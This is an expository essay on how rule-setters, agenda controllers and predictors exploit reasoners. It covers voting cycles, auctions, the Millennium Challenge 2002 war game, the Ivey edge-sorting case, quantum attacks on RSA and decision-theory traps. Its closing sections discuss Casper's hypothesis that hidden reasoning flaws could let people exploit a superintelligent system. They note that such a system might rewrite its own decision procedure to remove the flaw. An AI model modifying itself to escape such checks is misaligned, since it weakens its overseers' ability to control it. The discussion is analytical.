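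Even a perfect reasoner can't complete the unravelling if the seller might have no report to show. Suppose half of all sellers never had the car inspected, and can't prove it. Their cars average 3. Among the other half, sellers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and mix with them. Out of 100 sellers, 50 have no report and 20 are hiding a bad one, so the average score behind silence is

*(50 × 3 + 20 × 1.5) / 70 ≈ 2.57*

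Sellers whose cars are worth 3 or more still prefer to show the report, so the process stops there. A seller who knows the car is worth 1 can sell it for 2.57 by staying silent, even though the buyer has correctly estimated the average value of cars sold without a report. The buyer breaks even overall because the uninspected cars are worth more than 2.57 on average. A setter with something to hide therefore benefits when others believe the setter may know nothing.

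Scepticism doesn't help the judge either. The prosecutor chooses the test before he knows whether the defendant is guilty, so his choice of a weak test tells her nothing about this defendant, and he has no stronger result to hide. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a prosecutor who sees the result in private and may withhold it, provided that anything he says is verifiable. The possible outcomes are the same, because a judge who knows which test he ran can treat a missing result as a bad one for him. Unravelling can make a setter disclose facts he has, but it can't make him gather new ones.

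### Messages that fit every key

Tierney and the judge lacked information that no amount of calculation could have supplied. Cryptography offers the clearest contrast between a lack of information and a lack of computing power, because some codes rely on the attacker lacking the first and others on the attacker lacking the second.

A one-time pad is a secret list of random letters, as long as the message, that the sender and the recipient share in advance and use only once. With the letters numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, the sender adds each letter of the pad to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z. With the pad XQCM, the message RISE becomes OYUQ. The recipient subtracts the pad and recovers RISE.

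An eavesdropper who intercepts OYUQ can try all 456,976 possible four-letter pads. The pad XQCM gives RISE, but the pad JYJF gives FALL, and some pad gives every other four-letter text. Each text corresponds to exactly one pad, and all the pads are equally likely. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the eavesdropper's beliefs where they were:

*P(message | ciphertext) = P(message)*

If a cipher has what Claude Shannon called perfect secrecy, an eavesdropper who thought a message was 60% likely to be RISE before intercepting it should still think so afterwards. Shannon published a proof in 1949 that a cipher can have this property. The secrecy holds against an opponent with unlimited intelligence and time, although the eavesdropper still learns that someone sent a message, when they sent it and how long it was.

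The protection disappears if the sender uses the pad twice. Suppose the sender also encrypts HOLD with XQCM, which gives EENP. An eavesdropper who guesses that the first message was FALL can work out that the pad would be JYJF, but decrypting the second message with that pad gives VGEK, which is nonsense. Guessing RISE gives the pad XQCM, which decrypts the second message to HOLD. Most guesses about the first message now turn the second into nonsense, so skill at guessing helps again. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet makers of the pads had duplicated some pages.

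Secure one-time pads are hard to use because the two sides must share a secret as long as everything they will ever send. A setter who tosses a coin in matching pennies has an easier job, since nobody else has to know how the coin will land.

### Keys that a good enough reasoner could find

Public-key cryptography avoids the need for a shared secret by relying on a hard calculation. In RSA, a widely used system, the owner of a key multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product, N. Anyone can use N to encrypt a message. The owner can decrypt it using the primes, and cryptographers know of no practical way to do so without them. An eavesdropper has enough information to find the primes, because only one pair multiplies to N, but lacks the time or a fast enough method. A reasoner with unlimited time would find them.

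A 2048-bit key has about 617 digits, and nobody knows how to factor such a number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved it impossible either. Because a single division checks a proposed factor, such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. His method for factoring a number N uses the remainders when N divides the successive powers of another number, *g*. These remainders repeat. For N = 15 and *g* = 7, they run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then start again, so the period is 4. Halfway through the period the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a larger N, those two numbers usually share a factor with N, which a short calculation extracts. The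 quantum computer is needed only to find the period. When N has 617 digits, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders.

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which make frequent errors, so a machine must combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) estimates that factoring one such integer would take less than a week. The computer would need about 1,280 logical qubits in dense storage at 430 physical qubits each, 131 in active use at 1,352 each, and a working area of about 170,000 physical qubits. The total is 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounds up to a million. Each run would take about 12 hours, and the computer would need about nine runs on average.

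In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå had estimated that the attack would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. Both estimates assume the same hardware, with one error per 1,000 operations and connections only between neighbouring qubits on a square grid. The twentyfold reduction in qubits therefore came entirely from better methods: more compact arithmetic, denser storage, and a more efficient way to prepare the special states that some operations consume. Better reasoning about the problem had made the same published keys easier to break.

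Gidney sees no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. Four papers from 2026 change those assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* uses more efficient error-correcting codes. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* and *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* both use single atoms that the machine can move. The second of these divides its half a million qubits among six processors and a memory. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, relies on a superconducting design that strongly suppresses one of the two main kinds of error.

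| Estimate for a 2048-bit key | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, smallest machine at the same error rate | under 100,000 | 1 month |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, larger machine | 1 million | 8 hours |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* | about 102,000 | 97 days |
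| Pappalardo and colleagues, balanced design | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, fastest design | 610,530 | 1.25 hours |

A machine that needs fewer qubits isn't necessarily closer to being built. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and that nobody has yet simulated its codes extensively or built efficient software to decode their errors. These demands could make it harder to build than a larger, simpler machine. The estimate for cat qubits assumes about 100 years between errors of one type, far longer than anyone has measured. If those errors occurred about once an hour, the machine would need roughly 45,000 qubits. Most of the researchers behind that estimate work for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits. By March 2026, atomic machines had run error-corrected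 operations on up to 500 qubits and trapped more than 6,000 atoms, but factoring a 2048-bit key takes billions of logical operations in a row.

The owner of a key can't easily restore the advantage by making the key longer. By Gidney's figures, doubling it from 2048 to 4096 bits doubles the number of logical qubits an attacker needs and multiplies the number of the most resource-intensive operations by about six, but it also makes the owner's own decryption several times slower. Gidney supports a draft American timetable that would discourage vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. He doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he would rather security didn't depend on slow progress. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages today and decrypt them when a suitable machine exists. Waiting doesn't help the eavesdropper decrypt messages encrypted with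 a one-time pad, unless someone keeps a copy of the pad.

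## Rules: choosing the procedure, and changing it during play

A setter who writes the rules can gain an advantage even when everyone knows the options, the procedure and each other's preferences. Voting is the clearest case, because a committee chair who has no vote can sometimes choose the winner by setting the procedure.

### Who decides the order of the votes

Suppose three committee members have to choose one of three options.

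| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every option loses to one of the others by two votes to one, a pattern political scientists call a majority cycle.

The chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. If the members vote sincerely, each backing the option they like better, the option the chair saves for last always wins. To get A, the chair first puts B against C. B wins and then loses to A.

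Members who look ahead see that B would lose to A in the second vote, while C would beat A. The first vote is effectively a choice between A and C. Member 2 prefers B to C but votes for C, because if B won, it would then lose to A, member 2's last choice. C therefore wins the first vote and goes on to beat A in the second.

If the chair has the same preferences as member 1, C is the chair's worst possible result. But a chair who expects the members to look ahead can use a different order, with A against C first and then the winner against B. B would beat C in the second vote but lose to A, so member 3 votes for A in the first vote to avoid B, and A wins.

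| Option saved for last | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner if all look ahead | Winner if only member 2 looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | C | C |
| B | B | A | B |
| C | C | B | C |

When all three members look ahead, the chair can still get any of the three options, but when only member 2 looks ahead, no order produces A. One good reasoner with the right preferences can therefore limit the chair more than three good reasoners can.

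Foresight stops the chair from imposing an option that everyone ranks below another one, but the chair can still choose among the options in the cycle. Suppose there is also an option D, which every member ranks just below C. Members 2 and 3 still prefer D to A. The chair puts C against B, then the winner against A, then the winner against D. Sincere voters choose B, then A, then D, although all three of them prefer C to D. If the members look ahead, none of the twelve possible orders leads to D, but the chair can still get A, B or C.

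The chair's power also depends on the cycle. If one option beats each of the others, it wins in any order, and the chair can stop it only by keeping it off the agenda.

### McKelvey's theorem

No cycle arises when the options differ on a single scale, such as the rate of one tax, and each voter prefers rates closer to their own ideal. With an odd number of voters, the ideal of the middle voter then beats everything else. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied what happens when the options differ on two or more scales. The theorem assumes that:

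1. each voter has an ideal point and prefers points closer to it;
2. the group compares proposals two at a time by majority vote;
3. everyone votes sincerely;
4. no point beats or ties with all the others.

A series of majority votes can then lead from any policy to any other. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, a short online explanation, describes all the policies as belonging to the same cycle.

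Suppose a council of three is revising its budgets for roads and schools. The first member wants no change to either. The second wants £4 million more for roads and no change for schools, and the third wants £4 million more for schools and no change for roads. The current proposal adds £1 million to each.

| Vote | New proposal: roads | New proposal: schools | Members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
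| 1 | +3 | +3 | second, third |
| 2 | +3 | −3 | first, second |
| 3 | +7 | +1 | second, third |
| 4 | −7 | +1 | first, third |
| 5 | +3 | +11 | second, third |

The figures are rounded, since each proposal has to be very slightly closer than the last to what its two supporters want. After five votes, the council has added £11 million that nobody asked for to the schools budget. All three members prefer the original proposal and would vote for it if the chair let them.

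In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) showed that the result holds even when preferences aren't measured by distance, as long as they vary continuously and no two voters' preferences coincide locally. A setter can then generally design an agenda that reaches virtually any point, including points that everyone likes less than some alternative.

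Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that this overstates what a chair can do in practice. They use the yolk, the smallest circle that meets every line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. In the council example, its radius is about £1.2 million. A winning proposal can be farther from the circle's centre than the proposal it replaces, but only by less than twice the radius. The chair therefore needs at least five rounds of voting to take the council as far out as the table does, and the members would have to vote each time without asking where the votes were leading. A single vote can bring the council back. Feld and his colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably end near the centre.

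Another response is to change the procedure. Study notes titled *Shepsle, K. (1979), Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* describe a rule under which the group votes on one dimension at a time. On roads, the members want changes of 0, 4 and 0, so the middle position is no change. The middle position on schools is also no change. However the chair orders the votes, the council therefore leaves both budgets alone, as the first member wanted. The other two would prefer to add £2 million to each budget, but under this rule they can't vote on the two changes together. Whoever proposed the rule may therefore have decided the result, even after giving up control of the agenda.

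### A flying club and a laboratory

Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, tried out agenda control on a large flying club to which they belonged. The club was about to vote on how many aircraft to keep, and of which types, and the two researchers had their own preferences. They applied a theory of agendas to the club's decision, then ran several series of laboratory experiments to find out whether the outcome could have been an accident.

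In one voting procedure, people narrow the choice step by step by voting between sets of options. A club might first vote on whether to have any large aircraft, and then on how many. Voting sincerely is harder to define here than in a vote between two single options. Suppose two members both rank four fleets W, X, Y and Z, from best to worst, and have to choose between the pair W and Z and the pair X and Y. If one member goes for the favourite and the other wants to avoid the worst, the first will choose W and Z and the second will choose X and Y. If the chair instead groups W with X and Y with Z, both will choose W and X.

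Plott and Levine's model treats a voter's decision rule as random, so an agenda setter needs only a rough idea of how common each rule is, not a prediction of which one each person will follow. They conclude from the experiments that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". The club vote alone would be weak evidence, since it was a single decision and the researchers cared about the result.

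Plott and Levine wrote that controlling the agenda alone appeared to be enough to control a group's decision within a range of circumstances, but that nobody yet knew how wide that range was. Later, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob let the designer use subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules. In their experiments, the designer could steer the group towards his own preferences, and the participants thought the procedure was fair.

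### Rules that make skill worthless

Some rules leave a good strategist with nothing to gain. In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, each bidder submits one secret bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to them, and isn't colluding with anyone, can do no better than bid that amount.

Suppose the item is worth £100 to the reasoner. The table shows what the reasoner gains from three possible bids.

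| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding £90 | Gain from bidding £100 | Gain from bidding £120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80 | £20 | £20 | £20 |
| £95 | 0 | £5 | £5 |
| £110 | 0 | 0 | −£10 |

A bid of £100 is never worse than any other bid. Bidding less risks losing an item the reasoner could have bought at a profit, and bidding more risks paying more than the item is worth. A reasoner who could predict every rival bid would gain nothing from the predictions. They would be useful if the winner had to pay their own bid, because a reasoner who knew that the best rival bid was £80 could bid £81 and gain £19.

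The seller can add a reserve price, below which the item won't be sold. It works like one more bid. If the two highest bids are £100 and £80 and the reserve is £90, the winner pays £90 instead of £80, so the seller takes half of the £20 that the winner would have gained. Bidders still do best by bidding their true value.

In practice, the seller has to choose the reserve without knowing what the bidders will pay. Suppose there are two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100.

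| | No reserve | Reserve of £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's average revenue | £33.30 | £41.70 |
| Average gain of the two bidders together | £33.30 | £16.70 |
| Chance that the item goes unsold | 0 | 25% |

The £50 reserve halves what the bidders gain, and they can't do better by reasoning because they are already bidding optimally. The seller gains only about half of what the bidders lose. The rest is lost because the item goes unsold when neither bidder will pay £50, even though at least one of them wanted it.

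The bidders' main protection is that they can stay away. Suppose each must spend £10 preparing a bid before finding out what the item is worth to them. Without a reserve, each expects to gain £16.70 in the auction, so both take part. With the £50 reserve, each expects only £8.30 if both take part, which doesn't cover the £10. One bidder alone would expect £12.50, so only one takes part. The seller then averages £25, which is less than the auction would have raised with no reserve.

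A rule-setter who needs willing players can't write rules that leave them worse off than not playing. This limit is weaker when players would lose a lot by leaving, or when they don't notice how the rules hurt them, as may happen when an online marketplace decides which products to list first.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the American military held Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game set in 2007 that became known for a change of rules after the weaker side's attack succeeded. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran the game, says it involved more than 13,500 service members and tested "rapid decisive operations", a new approach to warfare. Some of them took part on training grounds and others through computer simulations. Drawing on interviews with most of the senior officials, Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, puts the cost at $250 million.

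The American side, Blue, had 350 people. The opposing side, Red, had 90 and represented a hostile force in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said just before the game that it was "free play" and that Red could win.

Blue sent Red an ultimatum with a deadline. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming whatever he did, and struck first. His forces had been using couriers and flashing lights instead of radio, which Blue could intercept. According to Zenko, they fired missiles from the land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed Blue's ships. In the simulation, 19 ships sank, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper said it was over in five or ten minutes.

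Van Riper (2002) described what followed in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a secret report he wrote three days before the game ended. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request to declassify it, and then released only part. In the report, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience assesses the damage ship by ship. He later took one cruiser off the list of losses, after finding that a flaw in the simulation had kept Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The game's controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that they had based this number on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. According to a Washington Post article carried by The Spokesman-Review, an adjudicator ruled that the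 attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war.

Red was already barred from starting major attacks at night when, on 29 July, the controllers rewrote the night rules so that Blue's land forces could start combat but Red's could not. From the same day, the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and the controllers planned to turn off any that survived. They also refused to let Red use chemical weapons. On 5 August, when Blue lacked the strength to capture four defended islands, they told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue couldn't find the Red commander in the simulation, so the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August. Van Riper had given up command six days into the game, though he stayed on as an adviser.

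Kernan defended these decisions at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had treated the event as an exercise, in which each side tries to win, when it was mainly an experiment on new methods of planning and command. Real troops were waiting to carry out landings, and their transport planes were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, Blue could have waited for chemical contamination to clear or landed somewhere else.

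Kernan also argued that the attack had succeeded partly because of how the game was set up. Shipping regulations had kept the real ships in training lanes near the coast. The simulation copied their positions, so Blue's fleet sat within sight of the enemy instead of over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off the simulated ships' defences, because the software made them fire at civilian ships and planes. He denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance, but said he regretted using the words "free play".

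These are good reasons not to treat the sinking as a forecast of a real battle, and the waiting troops were a good reason to refloat the fleet. But they don't make Blue's later success evidence that its methods worked. Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that "the end state was scripted" and that this had ensured a Blue victory.

The organisers learned something from the attack. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, said at the same briefing that Blue's new intelligence system had "obviously" failed, since its staff had no idea the strike was coming. Kernan said that two of the four main concepts, including this system, were not ready for adoption. Van Riper was already a well-known sceptic of those concepts when he came to the game, so he was not a neutral witness. But he and the organisers agree on most of what the controllers did,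 and disagree mainly about whether it was justified.

### The gambler who had the cards turned

The professional gambler Phil Ivey found an advantage in Punto Banco, a form of baccarat that normally leaves little room for skill. Mondaq's *Ivey v. Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords* explains that the dealer deals two or three cards to each of two positions, and gamblers bet on which position's total will be closer to nine.

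Ivey used a method called edge-sorting. On some packs the pattern on the back is not quite symmetrical, so one long edge looks slightly different from the other. If someone rotates the most useful cards 180 degrees and leaves the rest as they are, a player who knows the difference can recognise the useful cards while they are face down.

Ivey and another professional gambler, Cheung Yin Sun, played at Crockfords, a London casino, on 20 and 21 August 2012. In *Ivey v Genting Casinos UK Limited*, the trial judge, Mitting, recorded that Ivey won just over £7.7 million and that nobody disputed his method. Ivey never touched the cards. By pretending to be superstitious, he persuaded the croupier to turn particular cards and keep using the same packs. Crockfords refused to pay, and Ivey sued.

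The trial court held that it was cheating to use the croupier in this way when she didn't realise what her actions would lead to, according to Maitland Chambers' *Philip Ivey v Genting Casinos UK Ltd (T/A Crockfords Club)* (2014). Ivey maintained that he had won fairly. In the Supreme Court, the central question was whether cheating requires dishonesty. The five justices unanimously ruled against him in October 2017, as the Press Association's *Supreme Court dismisses poker player's challenge over £7.7m casino win* (2017) reported. They held that the contract between a gambler and a casino includes an unwritten term against cheating, and that a court can find a player broke it without separately finding dishonesty.

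The justices objected that Ivey had fixed the deck. A gambler who only noticed the uneven backs would have had a stronger case, because he would have been using information the casino had left in plain view. Ivey got a casino employee to rearrange the cards in a game that depends on nobody knowing which card comes next, and so in effect he gained control over how the deck was arranged without the casino knowing it.

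### Writing rules and rewriting them

A setter who writes the rules in advance has to guess what the other players will do. The seller in the auction example might set the reserve at £90 and miss another £10 that the winner would have paid, or set it at £110 and sell nothing. But a seller who can change the rules after seeing bids of £100 and £80 can announce a reserve of £99, or invent a rival bid of that amount, and leave the winner a gain of only £1.

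This also changes how the reasoner should play. A published rule commits the setter, so the reasoner can work out what each action will lead to and choose a best response, even if the rule is unfavourable. Bidding the full value is safe only because the seller can't use the bid to raise the price. If bidders expect the seller to do that, they should bid less, and the winner ends up paying roughly their own bid.

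Millennium Challenge had both kinds of rule. Before play began, the controllers let Blue's fleet reach the Gulf without interference from Red. Van Riper could plan around that rule, which put the ships within range of his missiles, but not around the refloating or the later scripting, because the controllers decided on those after seeing what he had done. Once they could do this, Red's skill affected the result only as far as they allowed.

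Rewriting the rules has drawbacks. An auctioneer who invents bids will lose customers if they find out. The controllers of the war game got their landings, but Van Riper concluded that the result was worth no more than a training exercise, and his complaint soon reached the Army Times.

Crockfords had less freedom than the controllers. It could withhold the money, but it had to persuade judges that Ivey had cheated and so broken a term that already applied when he played. An independent court therefore gives a reasoner some protection from a setter who wants to change the rules after losing. But the players may not know exactly what an unwritten term forbids until the court rules on it. The casino could have avoided the five-year dispute by telling its croupier not to turn the cards.

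## Opponents who can predict the reasoner or practise against a copy

Some opponents don't need to change the rules, because they can predict what the reasoner will do and prepare for it. This can backfire, as it did for Brams's predictor in Chicken, but it can also be decisive, as in Legg's construction, where the generator runs a copy of its opponent. Most predictors are less accurate than that, but a modest predictive edge can be enough to take money from a careful reasoner.

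### The adversarial offer

Philosophers disagree about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) judge an action only by what it would cause. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) judge it by the result they should expect on learning that they had taken it. The two groups usually make the same choice, but not in Newcomb's problem. A being offers a player a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. A follower of EDT takes only the closed box and probably gets $1,000,000, while a follower of CDT takes both because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

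Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) usually leave with less money, but they can reply that the being gave them worse boxes to choose from. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case where this reply is unavailable because the player could walk away without losing anything, yet still pays.

In the "adversarial offer", a buyer can buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

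Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted box 1, so its chance of being full is *p*₀ + *p*₂. The chance for box 2 is *p*₀ + *p*₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

*(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1*

At least one box therefore has at least a ½ chance of holding $3, so it is worth at least $1.50. A follower of CDT expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it.

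But whichever box he buys, the seller had predicted that purchase with probability 0.75. The box holds $3 only a quarter of the time, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and he loses an average of 25 cents. The two estimates differ because CDT values the boxes using his beliefs from before he took his own decision into account. Once he has paid, he too thinks his box is probably empty.

Any accuracy above 50% is enough for the seller if she adjusts the prize, so she only has to do slightly better than guessing which of the two boxes the buyer will take. Suppose she is right 51% of the time instead of 75%, and uses a prize of $2.02 instead of $3. One of the boxes still looks worth at least $1.01 to the buyer, but the box he buys contains 0.49 × $2.02 on average, or about 99 cents.

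### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the buyer is certain to lose money, rather than losing only on average. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer he can pay her 20 cents to cancel the offer.

On Monday, the buyer treats Tuesday's choice as an event to forecast. He knows he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays 20 cents to prevent it. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. He pays on Monday even if he follows EDT that day, as long as he expects to follow CDT on Tuesday.

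One remedy is to choose a plan for both days and stick to it. Buying nothing on either day is clearly better than paying on Monday, so a buyer who followed his best plan would keep the 20 cents. This doesn't help with the original offer, which involves only one decision. It's also unclear how the remedy works if the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and decision theory, makes the choice on Monday.

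### Coins, indecision and refusal

The seller's advantage depends on what else the buyer can do.

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a box | Predicts the box with 75% accuracy | −$0.25 |
| Tosses a coin to pick a box | Predicts one box and fills the other | +$0.50 |
| Tosses a coin to pick a box | Foresees the toss and fills neither | −$1.00 |
| Refuses | Anything | 0 |

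A fair coin that the seller can't predict therefore makes the original offer profitable for the buyer. But CDT never requires him to toss one. By its standard, the toss is at best as good as taking the box that looks fuller, so he may take that box. If the seller foresees the toss and fills neither box, a buyer who suspects this can decline the offer. The seller can instead watch the buyer and empty the boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a buyer who follows CDT picks a box without tossing and loses as before.

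In his blog post *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects to the version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer use. He thinks a choice should maximise expected value at the moment of choosing, when the buyer can already tell which way he is leaning. If the buyer leans towards box 1, he should think that the seller foresaw this and put more money in box 2. The same reasoning applies if he leans towards box 2, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than a follower of EDT, who buys nothing. If she can foresee it, he has no stable choice. Schwarz finds refusing intuitively better than buying in that case, but accepts that someone might say rationality gives no guidance.

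Even refusing isn't stable under CDT. A buyer who is sure he will refuse should expect the seller to have predicted this and filled both boxes, so he wants to buy one. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a more cautious buyer who considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the worst of them. Box 1 is probably empty under one set and box 2 under another, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so CDT can be modified to avoid the loss without giving up its best-known recommendation, though the buyer has to stop using a single set of probabilities.

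Experience doesn't help a buyer who sticks to the original reasoning. He already knows how accurate the seller is, so he learns nothing from another empty box, and in the next round one of the boxes again looks worth more than a dollar. A simpler learner that only recorded the average result of each action would find that buying loses an average of 25 cents while refusing loses nothing, and it would stop buying.

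### Whether such a seller could exist

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that people are predictable enough for the scheme to work. They cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that by October 2020 had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. But those players chose quickly, while the seller has to predict someone who may spend hours thinking about the seller's prediction.

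Neal (2026), a statistician at the University of Toronto, argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that deliberation can make a person almost impossible to predict when each tentative decision makes the other option look better. He objects to problems with this structure, but accepts that an ordinary Newcomb problem could really happen. A predictor with data on earlier players could sort people by background or habits and be right perhaps 80% of the time.

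His example is Newcomb insurance, a problem from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The closed box holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and the other box is empty. After choosing, the player bets on whether the prediction was right. For a player who plans to bet that it was wrong, the totals are:

| Player's plan | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
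| Take one box | $75 | $75 |
| Take two boxes | $175 | −$25 |

A player leaning towards one box thinks the predictor probably foresaw it, so two boxes look better. After switching, the player thinks the predictor foresaw two boxes, and one box looks better again. Neal imagines a display that shows the current choice, a button that changes it, and a bell that rings when ten minutes remain. The player doesn't know exactly when time will run out, and keeps pressing the button. The final choice depends on when the player last presses it, which an uncomfortable chair or a stray thought about dinner could change.

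Neal concludes that the predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts in detail, even to be right only 80% of the time. Nobody can simulate a person in that much detail. He also concludes that forbidding the player to randomise amounts to forbidding causal decision theory, because a player who follows it chooses at random.

Neal makes this argument only for Newcomb insurance and leaves open whether it extends to the adversarial offer. It probably does for a buyer who reasons as Schwarz recommends, because leaning towards either box makes the other seem more likely to contain money. It doesn't apply to a buyer who follows a first impression, or who gets tired after changing their mind twice and takes whichever box they had reached. A seller with records of how such buyers behave could still predict their choices correctly more than half the time.

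Programs are in a weaker position. Neal notes that if an AI system runs on a digital computer in an artificial environment, a predictor could duplicate its state, run the duplicate on a faster machine and learn its choice in advance. Indecision wouldn't protect the system, because the duplicate would waver in the same way and stop at the same point. The system would need a source of randomness that the predictor couldn't copy.

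An agent that knows about the duplicate has a further consideration, which is that it may be the duplicate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study what follows. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks it equally likely that it is the real player or the predictor's simulation, and wants the real player to do well. In the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. In reality, it forgoes $1,000. CDT now favours one box by

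*½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500*

The same idea can cover less accurate predictors. One that is right 75% of the time behaves like one that tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails and fills the box at random on heads. The agent's chance of being the simulation is one in four or one in three, depending on which of two disputed rules it uses to work out where it might be. CDT favours taking one box under either rule.

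Cooper and colleagues prove that this kind of reasoning can support the best advance plan in a wide range of problems, provided the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities. They acknowledge that their version of CDT works poorly when the agent can't randomise, as in the adversarial offer.

### Blackmail for the other kind of reasoner

Switching to EDT avoids the adversarial offer but creates another weakness. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an AI agent that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for her honesty has the agent's source code, so she can predict how it will respond to a message.

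Suppose she sends this message only if either the agent will pay her $100 million or the scandal has happened, but not both. An agent that follows EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it doesn't pay, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

| Agent's policy on receiving the message | When the message arrives | Average loss |
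|---|---|---|
| Pay | No scandal, 99.6% of the time | $100.2 million |
| Never pay | Scandal, 0.4% of the time | $0.6 million |

An agent that never pays hears from the researcher only when it has already lost the money. A follower of CDT would also refuse to pay, so each theory is safe from the scheme that exploits the other. The setter therefore needs to know which theory the agent uses in order to exploit it.

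### Weaknesses that ordinary tests would miss

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, uses examples like these to question the assumption that people could never reliably outsmart a system more intelligent than themselves. His "Achilles Heel hypothesis" holds that a highly successful agent, even a superintelligent one, can keep a flaw in its reasoning that leads it to make obviously bad choices when an opponent sets up the right situation. Such a flaw must meet four conditions:

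1. Developers can introduce it through design or training.
2. It remains in the system over time.
3. It causes failures in unusual situations.
4. It does little or no harm to performance in typical ones.

One of Casper's candidates is a repeated form of the adversarial offer. A predictor puts −$1 in the box it expects the agent to take and $3 in the other, and an agent that follows causal decision theory keeps playing despite losing every round. The game fits the third and fourth conditions well, since causal and evidential decision theory agree on most everyday decisions. A test made up of such decisions wouldn't show which agents would lose this game.

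The second condition is harder to satisfy. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer can see on Monday that he will choose badly on Tuesday, and is willing to pay to avoid it. Casper remarks that a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem would want to rewrite its own program. A system that can change how it makes decisions might therefore remove the weakness before anyone exploits it. The weakness is more likely to last in a system that can't modify itself or doesn't recognise the situation.

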